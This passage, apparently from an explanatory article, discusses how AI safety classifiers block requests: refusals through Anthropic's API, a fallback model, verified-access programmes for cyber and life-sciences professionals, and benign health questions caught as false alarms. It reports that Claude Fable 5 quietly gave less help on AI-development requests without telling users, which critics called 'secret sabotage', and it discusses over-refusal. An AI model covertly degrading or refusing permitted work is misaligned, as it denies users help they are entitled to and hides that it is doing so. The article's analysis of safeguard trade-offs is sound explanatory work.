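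Developers who use Anthropic's API may not get the substitute. According to The Batch, a flagged request there led to an outright refusal unless the developer had enabled the fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that developers still have to configure the fallback. In the exam-question test, which ran through Claude Code, the blocks appeared as error messages, and the test's author warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job.

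Telling the user about the switch makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user can rephrase the question or try another tool. Anthropic did this from the start for cybersecurity and biology, but for requests about developing AI models, Fable 5 gave less help without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down within two days of the launch.

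Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and so catch fewer benign requests. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised. A visible safeguard may therefore produce more false alarms, but each may be less harmful, and users can tell when they have met one.

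Verified access goes further by relaxing the safeguards for people who can show they need this. It lowers the prevalence of misuse among the users it covers. If checks on identity and purpose make misuse ten times rarer among approved users, a request with a 1% chance of being misuse from an anonymous user has about a 0.1% chance from an approved one, so the same cost ratio leads to fewer blocks. But approved users get a more capable tool, so a dishonest user or someone with a stolen account could do more damage.

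The conditions of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reflect that risk. Since October 2026 it has had three levels:

- Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals on a paid plan, such as independent researchers.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only.
- Specialized Access is also for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government.

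Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. By default it keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it is making strong login security compulsory. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because others could pass on or repurpose the capabilities. A parallel life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants by September, and Anthropic had expanded it by November.

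These programmes help professionals whose work the safeguards regularly block, but they do little for the people who ask the health questions. Someone who wants to know whether ovarian cancer is survivable has no credentials to submit and would not wait seven days for an answer, and so depends on the classifier learning to tell that question from a dangerous one.
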